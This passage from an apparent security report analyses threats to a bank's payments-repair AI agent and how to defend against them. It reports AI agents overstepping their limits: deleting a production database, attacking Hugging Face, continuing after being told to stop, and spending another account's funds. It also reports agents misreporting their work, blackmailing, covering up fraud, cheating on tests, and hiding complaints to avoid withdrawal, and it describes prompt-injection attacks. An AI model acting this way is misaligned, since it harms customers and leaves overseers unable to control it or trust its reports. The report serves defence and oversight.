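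The loss of usefulness can be greater still. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn includes tasks where the agent has to plan as it goes and act on helpful instructions from third parties. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites the benchmark's own study as finding that CaMeL completed none of them. This is to be expected, because a planner that never reads outside text cannot follow steps that appear only there. That paper also presents GAAP, a system that completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. However, GAAP controls where private data may go, so this result does not show that it would keep a fraudster's account number out of a payment.

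*The LLMbda Calculus* offers a different compromise, in which the agent's planner can approve particular uses of outside data before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models it blocked all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file. This case matters to banks because payments work routinely involves following instructions in documents.

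CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it, and how failed attempts can leak information when the system retries. A bank that relies on labels therefore has to test the code that tracks them.

A simpler rule, which needs no labels, is never to give one agent private data, exposure to hostile text and a channel for sending data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Copilot had all three in EchoLeak. But the rule addresses data theft, and a fraudster who wants money needs only hostile text and an agent that can pay. Removing the payments-repair agent's access to customer records would protect those records but would not prevent the $9,000 fraud.

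### The payments-repair agent with a separate reader

The bank could rebuild the payments-repair agent with the dual LLM pattern and labels:

1. The planner reads the system prompt and the task, and writes a plan for the case. It never reads messages, records or memory.
2. The reader, which has no tools, reads the other bank's message and returns one of six reason codes, such as "invalid account number". Ordinary code rejects any other answer.
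3. If the code is "invalid account number", a program searches the customer's past payments for the same payee name and an account number that differs by one missing digit.
4. The release tool accepts the new number only if its label shows that it came from this search.
5. All other cases go to a clerk.

A hostile message can now influence only the choice among six codes. The fraudster can waste a clerk's time or start an unnecessary search, but cannot supply an account number. The Norfield error would also disappear, because the program compares full names. The search should exclude the agent's own past repairs until someone has confirmed them, or the agent could use one wrong release to justify another.

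The new design would send more work to clerks. A clerk would have to handle every message that gives legitimate new details, for example because a supplier has changed banks. If the agent lost the same share of its work as CaMeL with GPT-5.2 did, about 44%, roughly 650 of its 1,500 daily releases would go back to clerks, enough work for 13 people. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because this agent does only one kind of task and its developers can design the policy around it. The bank could measure the loss by testing the design on past payments before deciding.

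If the planner writes nearly the same plan every time, the developers could write that plan themselves and remove the planner. The system would then be a workflow in Anthropic's sense, with a language model that only sorts messages into six codes. Clerks would have to handle the unusual failures, but a reviewer could again tell from the source code what determines each release.

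## Identity, delegated authority and least privilege

The redesigned payments-repair agent still needs a control that decides whether each release may go ahead, based on who is asking and whose permission they have. Banks have long had ways to establish both for staff and ordinary software, but an agent may act for one clerk and, minutes later, for the whole payments department.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the requester may do what it asks. When the agent asks to release a $4,200 payment, the release tool authenticates it by checking the agent's credential, such as a cryptographic key. The tool then authorises the release by checking that the amount is below $10,000. The agent can release payments only because the payments manager, who may release them, has allowed it to release some. This permission to act on behalf of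 a person, a team or the bank is called delegated authority.

### Three ways to hold access

An agent can have its own identity, use the identity of the person it works for, or share a service account, which is a login for programs. Suppose a clerk, Maria, is allowed to release payments of up to $50,000, and the bank already has a service account for its reconciliation and reporting programs.

| How the agent gets access | Who appears in the log | Whose limits apply | What fails |
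|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | The agent | The agent's: below $10,000 | A trainee who may not release payments asks the agent to do it |
| Maria's login | Maria | Maria's: up to $50,000 | The agent approves its own $18,000 proposal, and the log names Maria |
| Shared service account | The account | Everything that any of the programs needs | Nobody can tell which program released a payment, and closing the account stops all of them |

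Lending the agent Maria's login is the quickest option to set up and probably the worst for a bank. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability, particularly in financial transactions, where nobody should be able to deny what they did. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told an October conference that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

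Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes a better way to act for a person. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), he recommends that the agent keep its own identity and attach the person's to each request. The agent can then do only what both may do:

permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions

If Maria asks the agent to release $18,000, the request is blocked because it exceeds the agent's limit, which is lower than hers. An $8,000 request from the trainee is also blocked, because the trainee has no release rights. The log records both the user and the agent each time.

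Thakker uses the agent's identity alone when the agent does a job for the business rather than a task for one person. The payments-repair agent needs both arrangements because it works through a shared queue and also takes tasks from clerks.

JPMorganChase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, draws a similar distinction. An agent can act as an independent identity, a representative of an individual or a privileged system actor, and each role has different consequences for authorisation and accountability. The bank wants to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software. Depending on the use, its records would also identify who invoked, approved, configured or supervised the agent. JPMorganChase is still building the framework for these practices, so the paper shows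 what a large bank considers necessary but not that the bank has achieved it.

Good attribution helps an investigator but does not ensure that a release is correct. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while appearing legitimate in the audit log.

### The confused deputy

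None of these arrangements stops a fraudster whose message leads the agent to release $9,000. The fraudster never logs in, so the release tool has only the agent's identity to check. The agent uses its own authority on a stranger's behalf, which makes it the kind of confused deputy that David C warned about.

Ordinary programs can have this flaw too. Suppose a bank's print service can open every file, and an employee asks it to print a salary list that they are not allowed to read. If the service checks only its own permissions, it prints the list. Every print job arrives with the employee's login, so developers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions.

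The same fix is difficult for an agent because text from several authors can lead to a single release request, and the request does not show how much each author contributed. Unlike the print service, which only prints, the model also chooses which of its permissions to use. Amazon Web Services adds that agents work at greater scale and speed than people, so their excess privileges can lead to more damage.

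Hiding the credential from the model does not help much against this attack. A credential proxy is a program that holds the credential and attaches it to the agent's calls, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal it. But the fraudster can still use the credential by getting the agent to make a call through the proxy. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions".

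NIST's position is that stopping such an attack takes several controls together, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. For the payments-repair agent, they would work roughly as follows:

- Delegation: each request identifies the case and the person or team for whom the agent is acting.
- Least privilege: the agent can reach only the records and functions that repairs need.
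- Policy separation: the limits are stored where the model cannot change them.
- Deterministic decisions: ordinary code, not a model, allows or refuses the release.

Each control leaves a gap if the bank uses it alone, as the $10,000 limit does for the $9,000 fraud.

### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. A developer can read a conventional program's code and list every table it opens. But the payments-repair agent's task is given as a sentence, "Repair failed payments", which names no tables. One repair may need only the payee's past account numbers, while another may need a company's former name because the payer used the old one.

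*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), requests public comment on how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but does not offer an answer. Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that agents commonly receive their permissions when they are created, and that these may be broader than necessary because it is hard to define the access a single task needs.

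If the bank grants an agent only the access it uses in a trial, it may leave out access the agent rarely needs and include access it does not need. If one payment repair in 5,000 needs a former company name, a one-day trial of 2,000 repairs has about a 67% chance of containing no such case. Over ten days the chance falls to about 2%. A longer trial does not prevent unnecessary access, however. An agent with broad access may read whole customer records for convenience when two fields would do, and the bank would then grant it access to the whole record.

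Starting with too little access is safer. The agent gets only the fields the developers can justify, and a case that needs anything else goes to a clerk. Someone reviews the refused requests each week and decides which to allow in future. Clerks will have more work at first, and the reviewer has to resist approving everything to shorten the queue.

The bank can also separate preparing an action from carrying it out. Thakker would let an agent that manages computer infrastructure propose changes, which would then go through the same review as an engineer's. The payments-repair agent already has separate tools for proposing details and releasing payments, so the bank could give a new version only the proposal tool until it has evidence about how that version would release payments.

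### Rights for each action

An application-level right lets the payments-repair agent call the release tool for any payment below $10,000 at any hour, while an action-level right lets it release one specific payment once, for a fixed amount and to a fixed account. JPMorganChase favours authorisation that takes context into account, and argues that the central question for agents extends to "what action is permitted, under what circumstances, under whose authority, and with what evidence".

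Before each release, the tool could send the agent's identity, the case number, the account and the amount to a policy service, a program that answers only "allow" or "refuse". The service might allow the release if all these conditions hold:

- The payment has failed, and nobody has released it since.
- The amount matches the original instruction and is below $10,000.
- The customer has paid this account before, under exactly the same payee name.
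- The agent's total for the day stays below $2 million.

These rules would stop the duplicate payment, the Norfield error and most versions of the $9,000 fraud, and add the daily limit that the original specification lacks.

Checking every action guards against changes that happen after an agent starts work. For example, a payment may already have gone out, or an employee may have moved to another department. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post by the authorisation software company Permit.io, notes that the advisory describes attackers exploiting rights that a system checked only at start-up. Permit.io has a commercial interest because it sells software for these checks, but the danger is real for any agent that runs all day.

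Delay is a weak objection to checking each tool call. If a repair takes six calls and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add 0.3 seconds, which is probably less than the model takes to write one request. Across 2,000 repairs, that totals ten minutes. Delay would matter much more in a system that approves card purchases while customers wait at a till.

Maintaining the rules takes more work. A bank with 300 agents, six tools per agent and five rules per tool has 9,000 rules. Reviewing each rule for 15 minutes a year takes 2,250 hours, which is more than a full-time job, and staff must also update the rules whenever a data format or procedure changes. Out-of-date rules may block legitimate payments, which puts pressure on staff to loosen the rules.

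The policy service can also fail, and Permit.io's post describes the resulting choice between halting critical work and continuing without the check. If the payments-repair agent stopped for one hour of a ten-hour day, about 200 cases would go to clerks, a day's work for four people. If it continued, it could release money for an hour with nothing checking the account. The bank should therefore stop releases if the service fails, though it might let the agent keep preparing proposals.

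Granting a separate right for each action seems worth the extra access decisions when the agent releases money. For reading records, granting access for one case at a time would require fewer decisions. The agent would get access to the records of the customer making the payment when it opens a case and lose it when the case closes. This would also prevent the agent from compiling a file on 500 customers while working on a single case.

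Checks on individual actions can still enforce only what their rules express. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose a record of the user, role, permitted data, allowed tools and expiry time. Software checks this record at every search, tool call and memory access, and refuses the operation if the record is missing. They acknowledge that this blocks requests outside an agent's scope but not a valid request whose contents an attacker has influenced. They have not tested the design in production.

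### Information barriers and combined data

A bank may hold confidential information about one customer that would be valuable to another. For example, staff who advise on a takeover know about it before investors do. The bank uses an information barrier, a set of rules and access limits between departments, to keep this information from colleagues who trade shares or serve other customers.

An agent can breach an information barrier by combining information that its user is allowed to see. Suppose that Harwick plc is secretly preparing to buy Tessel plc, and both are customers of the bank that owns the payments-repair agent. Harwick's payment records show a fee to a law firm with the reference "Project Heron". Tessel's customer record lists a new contact at a firm that specialises in company sales. A message from another bank about a failed Harwick payment mentions an account for holding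 a purchase price. Payments staff are allowed to see each of these items. When a clerk asks why Harwick's payments keep failing, the agent replies that Harwick appears to be buying Tessel, which gives the clerk information that the barrier exists to contain.

Access controls miss what an agent can infer by combining records because they check each read separately. Someone permitted to see three facts is not necessarily permitted to see what follows from them. Reviewing combinations of data stores would not be enough, because the danger depends on which customers' information the agent combines. Customer records, payment records, other banks' messages and memory form only 11 combinations of two or more stores, but 100,000 business customers form about five billion pairs.

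A clerk could make the same inference, but sees far fewer customers' records and may have been trained on what not to pursue. The agent could also use its memory in ways that breach ordinary customer confidentiality, for example by citing one customer's dealings with a supplier to explain to a clerk why another customer's payment to that supplier failed.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve have been questioning banks about AI during routine examinations, including whether tools can "access or infer data beyond authorized limits", according to a Reuters report of 12 June 2026 carried by CNA. A bank could show that every read was permitted and still be unable to show whether a tool can infer restricted data from what it read. Reuters cited anonymous sources, who said that supervisors were gathering information rather than prescribing controls. The OCC did not respond and the Fed declined to comment.

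Labels like CaMeL's could restrict the agent's answer to people who are allowed to read every record used to produce it. But the clerk in the example is allowed to read all three items, so the labels would still let the clerk see the answer. Booth and colleagues also leave open how to set the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated.

Preventing the agent from combining the facts is more reliable than judging the result. If its access were limited to one case, the agent could not open Tessel's record while repairing a Harwick payment. The bank would also have to keep the agent's memory separate for each customer, or the agent could reconnect the facts through its notes. The drawback is that the agent could no longer apply what it learned in one customer's case, such as a supplier's change of bank, to another's. Even with these limits, Harwick's own records might reveal the deal, so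 the bank may need to keep customers with confidential transactions out of the agent's queue.

### Standards for agent identity

No single standard yet covers all of this. The closest to a common base is OAuth 2.0, an established standard that lets one system give another limited access through a token, a digital pass that the receiving system checks. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, relies on OAuth for authorisation. NIST's August post also discusses standards that could fill particular gaps.

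| Standard | What it does | Use in the payments-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | Proves that the caller is the agent's program |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a key that its holder must prove it has | Makes a stolen token useless without the key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a token describe a detailed, specific permission | Limits a token to one payment and amount |
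| AuthZen | Gives applications a common way to ask a policy service for a decision | Carries the "allow or refuse" request |
| Transaction Tokens | Aims to carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of programs | Would show which person or agent began the request |

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. More than 600 responses to its February concept paper helped to shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should be an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but a bank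 that registers an agent before the guide is published has to choose its own combination of standards and technology.

Digital identity specialists are similarly cautious. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, concludes that existing frameworks can handle simple agents but that delegated authority raises unresolved questions for more autonomous ones. The payments-repair agent is fairly simple in this respect if it works alone.

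### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to $500 and can ask the payments-repair agent for help. A hostile customer persuades the customer-service agent to request the release of a $9,000 payment. The payments-repair agent has authority for that amount, so the payment goes through. The customer-service agent has in effect raised its own limit from $500 to just under $10,000. A bank that lets teams reuse each other's agents, as Lloyds does, has more places where this could happen.

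The remedy is to let each step reduce authority but never increase it. The release tool would apply the lowest limit in the chain, here $500, and refuse the request. To do that, it needs a record of the whole chain. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth's methods for acting on someone's behalf can support one step, but identity, accountability and scope can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B invokes C.

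JPMorganChase recommends avoiding implicit trust between agents and keeping "delegated-lineage records". These should let an investigator reconstruct who authorised an important action, under which scope, and how that authority changed as it was delegated. For the $9,000 request, the record would show the customer's request, the $500 limit, the second agent's $10,000 limit and the release tool's decision. A stored record can help the bank explain the loss afterwards, but the bank can prevent the loss if the release tool checks the record before paying.

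Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts part of this chain into signed documents. The protocol lets shopping agents pay on a person's behalf. Its second version, from April 2026, covers purchases made while the person is away, which work as follows:

1. The person approves "open mandates", signed statements of what the agent may buy and spend. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
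2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
3. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that purchase. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can move it to a different purchase.
4. The merchant and the payment provider check the signatures, the fingerprint and the person's limits before the money moves.

A bank could apply this idea to its own agents. For example, the payments manager could sign a mandate, valid until Friday, that lets an agent release payments below $10,000 each and $2 million a day in total. The release tool would check each payment against the mandate, so the agent could not enlarge its authority by misreading its prompt. Because the mandate is signed, the manager could not later deny having granted that authority.

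The signatures protect the decision after the agent has made it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high. One of the eight is false information that reaches the agent before it signs. For example, a person allows up to $100 for running shoes, and a dishonest product description steers the agent to a poor pair at $99. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, but the person did not want those shoes. A fraudster's message could likewise lead the payments-repair agent to produce a properly signed release to the wrong account.

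The ratings rank threats but do not estimate how often they occur. Aviv and colleagues scored each threat as if there were no defences, and found no complete public deployment to examine, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they built themselves. Their analysis still shows why a chain of agents needs more than valid signatures. In one arrangement they studied, the buyer's and the merchant's agents use the same tool server, so an attacker who controls it can mislead both. A bank that added a second agent to check the payments-repair agent's work would have the same weakness if both agents read account numbers through the same compromised tool.

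## Harm from the agent without an attacker

Signed mandates and checks on each release mainly guard against a fraudster, a dishonest employee or an agent that one of them has misled. The payments-repair agent can also cause a loss when nobody is acting dishonestly. Whether the threat model should cover such a loss depends partly on what the bank considers the agent to be.

### Threat actor, insider, defect or hazard

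Threat actors are people or groups. Some are insiders, who misuse their legitimate access deliberately or through carelessness. A defect is a flaw in a product or its specification that makes the product do something its owner did not want. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, a system is in a hazardous state if its agent can release payments to unconfirmed accounts, even when every account number is correct.

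"Threat actor" and "insider" both suggest a person with a motive, and the "synthetic employee" idea has the same problem. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) uses a broader term, "threat source", which covers adversaries, mistakes by staff, failures of equipment or software, and natural disasters. It suits an agent better because the bank does not have to decide whether a program can have intentions.

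Which notion fits best depends on what the agent did. In the Norfield error, the agent does the job the bank gave it but pays the wrong one of two companies with similar names, so this is a defect in its accuracy.

Suppose a clerk tells the agent, "Clear the queue before the five o'clock cut-off." Sixty payments remain, and for 20 of them the records suggest two possible account numbers. The agent picks the likelier number each time and releases all 60. If the likelier number is right 80% of the time, four payments go to the wrong account. The agent has read the goal too literally, because the clerk wanted it to release the payments it could confirm and pass the rest on. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier calls AI systems' unsanctioned behaviour "genie behavior", a term that fits this case.

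A scope violation is an action outside the agent's approved purpose or authority, whether or not an attacker caused it. Suppose the release tool accepts a supervisor's override code for payments of $10,000 or more, and a supervisor has typed that code into a note on a payment record. While repairing an $18,000 payment, the agent reads the note and enters the code. The supplier gets the right amount, but the agent had no authority to release the payment.

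*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database.

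An agent might also pursue a goal the bank did not set. Suppose the agent reads in the payments manual that the bank will withdraw it if more than 1% of its repairs are wrong, and it starts leaving complaints about wrong payments out of its notes to clerks. It may be doing this to stay in service, which nobody told it to do. This case is the hardest to recognise, because the same omission could be a mistake in summarising. A tester could remove the sentence about withdrawal from the manual and see whether the complaints reappear in the notes.

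| Case | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Closest notion | Would a clearer instruction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong Norfield company | No | Defect in accuracy | Only a little |
| Clears the queue by guessing | Only if the bank had ruled out guessing | Defect in the instruction | Probably |
| Uses the override code | Yes | Insider | Somewhat, but removing the code would help more |
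| Leaves out complaints | Yes | Insider | Uncertain |

"Hazard" covers all four, because each depends on the agent being able to do something harmful that nobody has to confirm.

### Listing the agent as a threat source

A threat model normally lists adversaries and places them outside the trusted components. The payments-repair agent is a trusted component, with its own credential and permission to release money. If agents sometimes exceed their authority without an attacker, a threat model that lists only adversaries omits a source of harm.

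Threat models are slightly broader than has been argued. Banks already consider dishonest clerks, and NIST's guide includes accidents and software failures. But a team using only STRIDE would ask who might misuse the agent, and could complete the checklist without asking what the agent might do by itself.

OpenAI lists two pathways to severe cyber harm for GPT-6 Astra: malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US bank supervisors want to know what stops banks' agents from exceeding their authority and how banks can shut them down. A bank could answer much of this with a threat model that lists the agent itself as a source of harm.

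METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a structure that would work for such an entry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. The report may be somewhat lenient, because companies could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and METR held back some unflattering claims.

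For the payments-repair agent, the means are the release tool and any codes in the records it reads. The opportunity is the 1,450 daily releases that fall outside the supervisor's sample of 50. The team can fill in "motive" without a theory of what the agent wants, by listing conditions that make overstepping the easiest way to finish a task, such as a deadline or a target for the number of repairs.

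### Evidence from tests

Early evidence came from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, and others had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Models from every developer resorted to harmful insider behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking documents, in at least some runs. The models are now old, and the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to reach their goals. The researchers knew of no such case in real use.

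A follow-up, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), notes that this research mostly tests whether an agent will act against its company. It instead tests what agents do when the company's interest conflicts with the law or ethics, and describes agents covering up fraud. Loyalty to the bank is therefore not enough to make an agent safe. An agent that hid a duplicate payment to protect the bank's figures would harm a customer and might involve the bank in an offence.

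In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had tested on cyber challenges tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts a model as cheating if it does something forbidden or outside the task's scope in order to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

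That month, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

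According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test problem. But Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as out of scope. This matters more to a bank than malice, because an agent that breaks a rule it has correctly identified will not necessarily behave better if someone explains the rule again. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but the investigators say no undisclosed redaction affected their conclusions.

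AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller incident in its own tests. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

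The overall rate of about 8% conceals a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models may not be safer. Even if they misbehaved in one run in 20, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

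In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that outside testers also found that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. If the payments-repair agent has to ask a clerk before acting, code should block the action until the clerk approves it.

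Yet in realistic browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions. The results may differ because hacking challenges and office work are different tasks. They suggest that a bank cannot judge an agent's tendency to overstep from how new its model is or from its record in another kind of work.

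After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the safety work had delayed its research. The pause shows that a developer considered the problem serious enough to slow its own work, though not how often the models overstep.

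### Are the tests too artificial?

The exact percentages may not apply to a bank's payments agent, because it presumably will not be asked to hack anything and its developers will presumably leave the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

Some agents may also have treated the exercise as fictional. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real organisation.

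Agents have also overstepped in ordinary work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them and continued after she told it to stop, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but it appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory when the agent condensed her much larger real inbox. The payments-repair agent could lose a rule in the same way during a long session.

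METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases came from METR's own capability tests, 2 from companies that reported anonymously, and 24 from public documents, most of which METR believes describe real use. Twenty-five of the 44 involved deception as well as overreach. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Because 21 of the public cases come from Anthropic's own reports, the list partly reflects which developers publish their failures.

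The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases inside businesses in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The Russian news outlet RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* adds that Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports, of which 344 concerned companies. The RIAMO article puts the number of cases with real damage at 137, so the count of 188 may use a looser definition. In 65 cases the agent deleted data. In another case, an internal agent at Amazon Web Services disabled part of a production environment, leaving a service down for about 13 hours.

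Cyera sells products that monitor agents. Nobody knows how many agents worked without incident over the same period. Almost all the agents in Cyera's cases could use a command line or a code repository. The payments-repair agent can use neither. The cases show that the problem occurs in businesses, but not how often the payments-repair agent would overstep.

SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. A much lower rate would still matter to the bank. If the payments-repair agent exceeded its authority in one repair in 10,000, it would do so about once every five days.

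A bank can learn more from the conditions that led to these incidents than from the rates. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, likewise says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away.

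Some of the payments-repair agent's tasks will be impossible, for example if a supplier has closed its account and not provided a new one. The agent therefore needs an acceptable way to stop. The bank should count sending such a case to a clerk as a completed task, not a failure that lowers the agent's score.

### Is this just an ordinary defect?

Brinsa objects that calling an agent "rogue" hides the role of the people who gave it authority. At PocketOS, someone had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. AISI accepts some responsibility for its own incident. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within its permitted scope. On this view, the bank should fix the specification as it would any other defect, without changing the threat model.

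Whoever left an override code in a payment record is still responsible for it, even if the threat model lists the agent as a threat source. But better specifications would probably not prevent every case of agent misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt named several systems as out of scope, and AISI says some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

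An agent's tendency to overstep is also harder to remove than an ordinary defect. A developer can add a missing check to the release tool and repeat the test to confirm the fix. If the agent uses an override code, the developer can tell it not to, but cannot confirm from the source code that it will never do so again. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to a model's training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A bank that rents its model from a supplier could not do this itself.

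The bank should therefore record both problems. The code in the payment record is a defect that staff can remove today, but the threat model should still cover what the agent could do with any other code it finds.

### Does the cause matter if containment is the same?

A limit on releases works whether the agent oversteps because of a fraudster, a mistake or the pursuit of its task, which is a good reason to put limits in code. But some controls depend on the cause. A detector that looks for hostile text would find nothing in the queue-clearing case, because the clerk's instruction was honest. Labels that block outsiders' data would not stop the agent from using an override code that a supervisor had written.

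The cause also affects which evidence the bank can trust. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a training task in which an OpenAI model needed test currency. The model found some in someone else's account, reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned, and spent them. Its final report did not say where the money came from. The currency had no real value. OpenAI took three months to discover the incident, and concluded that the model had relied on its own view of the likely harm when it needed the account holder's consent.

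A payments manager who relied on the agent's summaries could miss the same behaviour. The bank should reconstruct what happened from records kept by the tools and the payment system, which the agent cannot edit. Outside organisations affected by an agent may not notice its actions either. In October, India's computer emergency agency said that AI developers' agents had exceeded their assigned tasks and reached live systems at Indian organisations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of those organisations had noticed.

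A second agent that checks the first may help less than a bank expects. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the platform, then continued after another agent wrote "GO". If the payments-repair agent could send messages to its checker, it might likewise persuade the checker to approve a release. The checker should instead read the payment records directly and compare them with the proposed release.

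### Analysing the hazard with STPA

Safety engineers have a way to analyse such failures without naming an attacker. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats an accident as a failure to control a system safely. Every part may work as designed and the system may still cause a loss, as in the Norfield error. The analysis has four steps, shown here for the queue-clearing case:

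1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a customer's money going to the wrong recipient. The hazard is that the bank releases a payment before anyone has confirmed that the account belongs to the payee.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. The payments manager sets limits, clerks give the agent tasks, and the agent sends requests to the release tool, which passes payments to the payment system. The agent gets back a message that the payment went through. A complaint from the supplier may take a week and goes to a clerk.
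3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe action could happen, and write requirements that prevent it.

For the third step, the team considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

| How the command can be unsafe | For the release of a payment |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A confirmed payment misses the cut-off, and the supplier receives it late |
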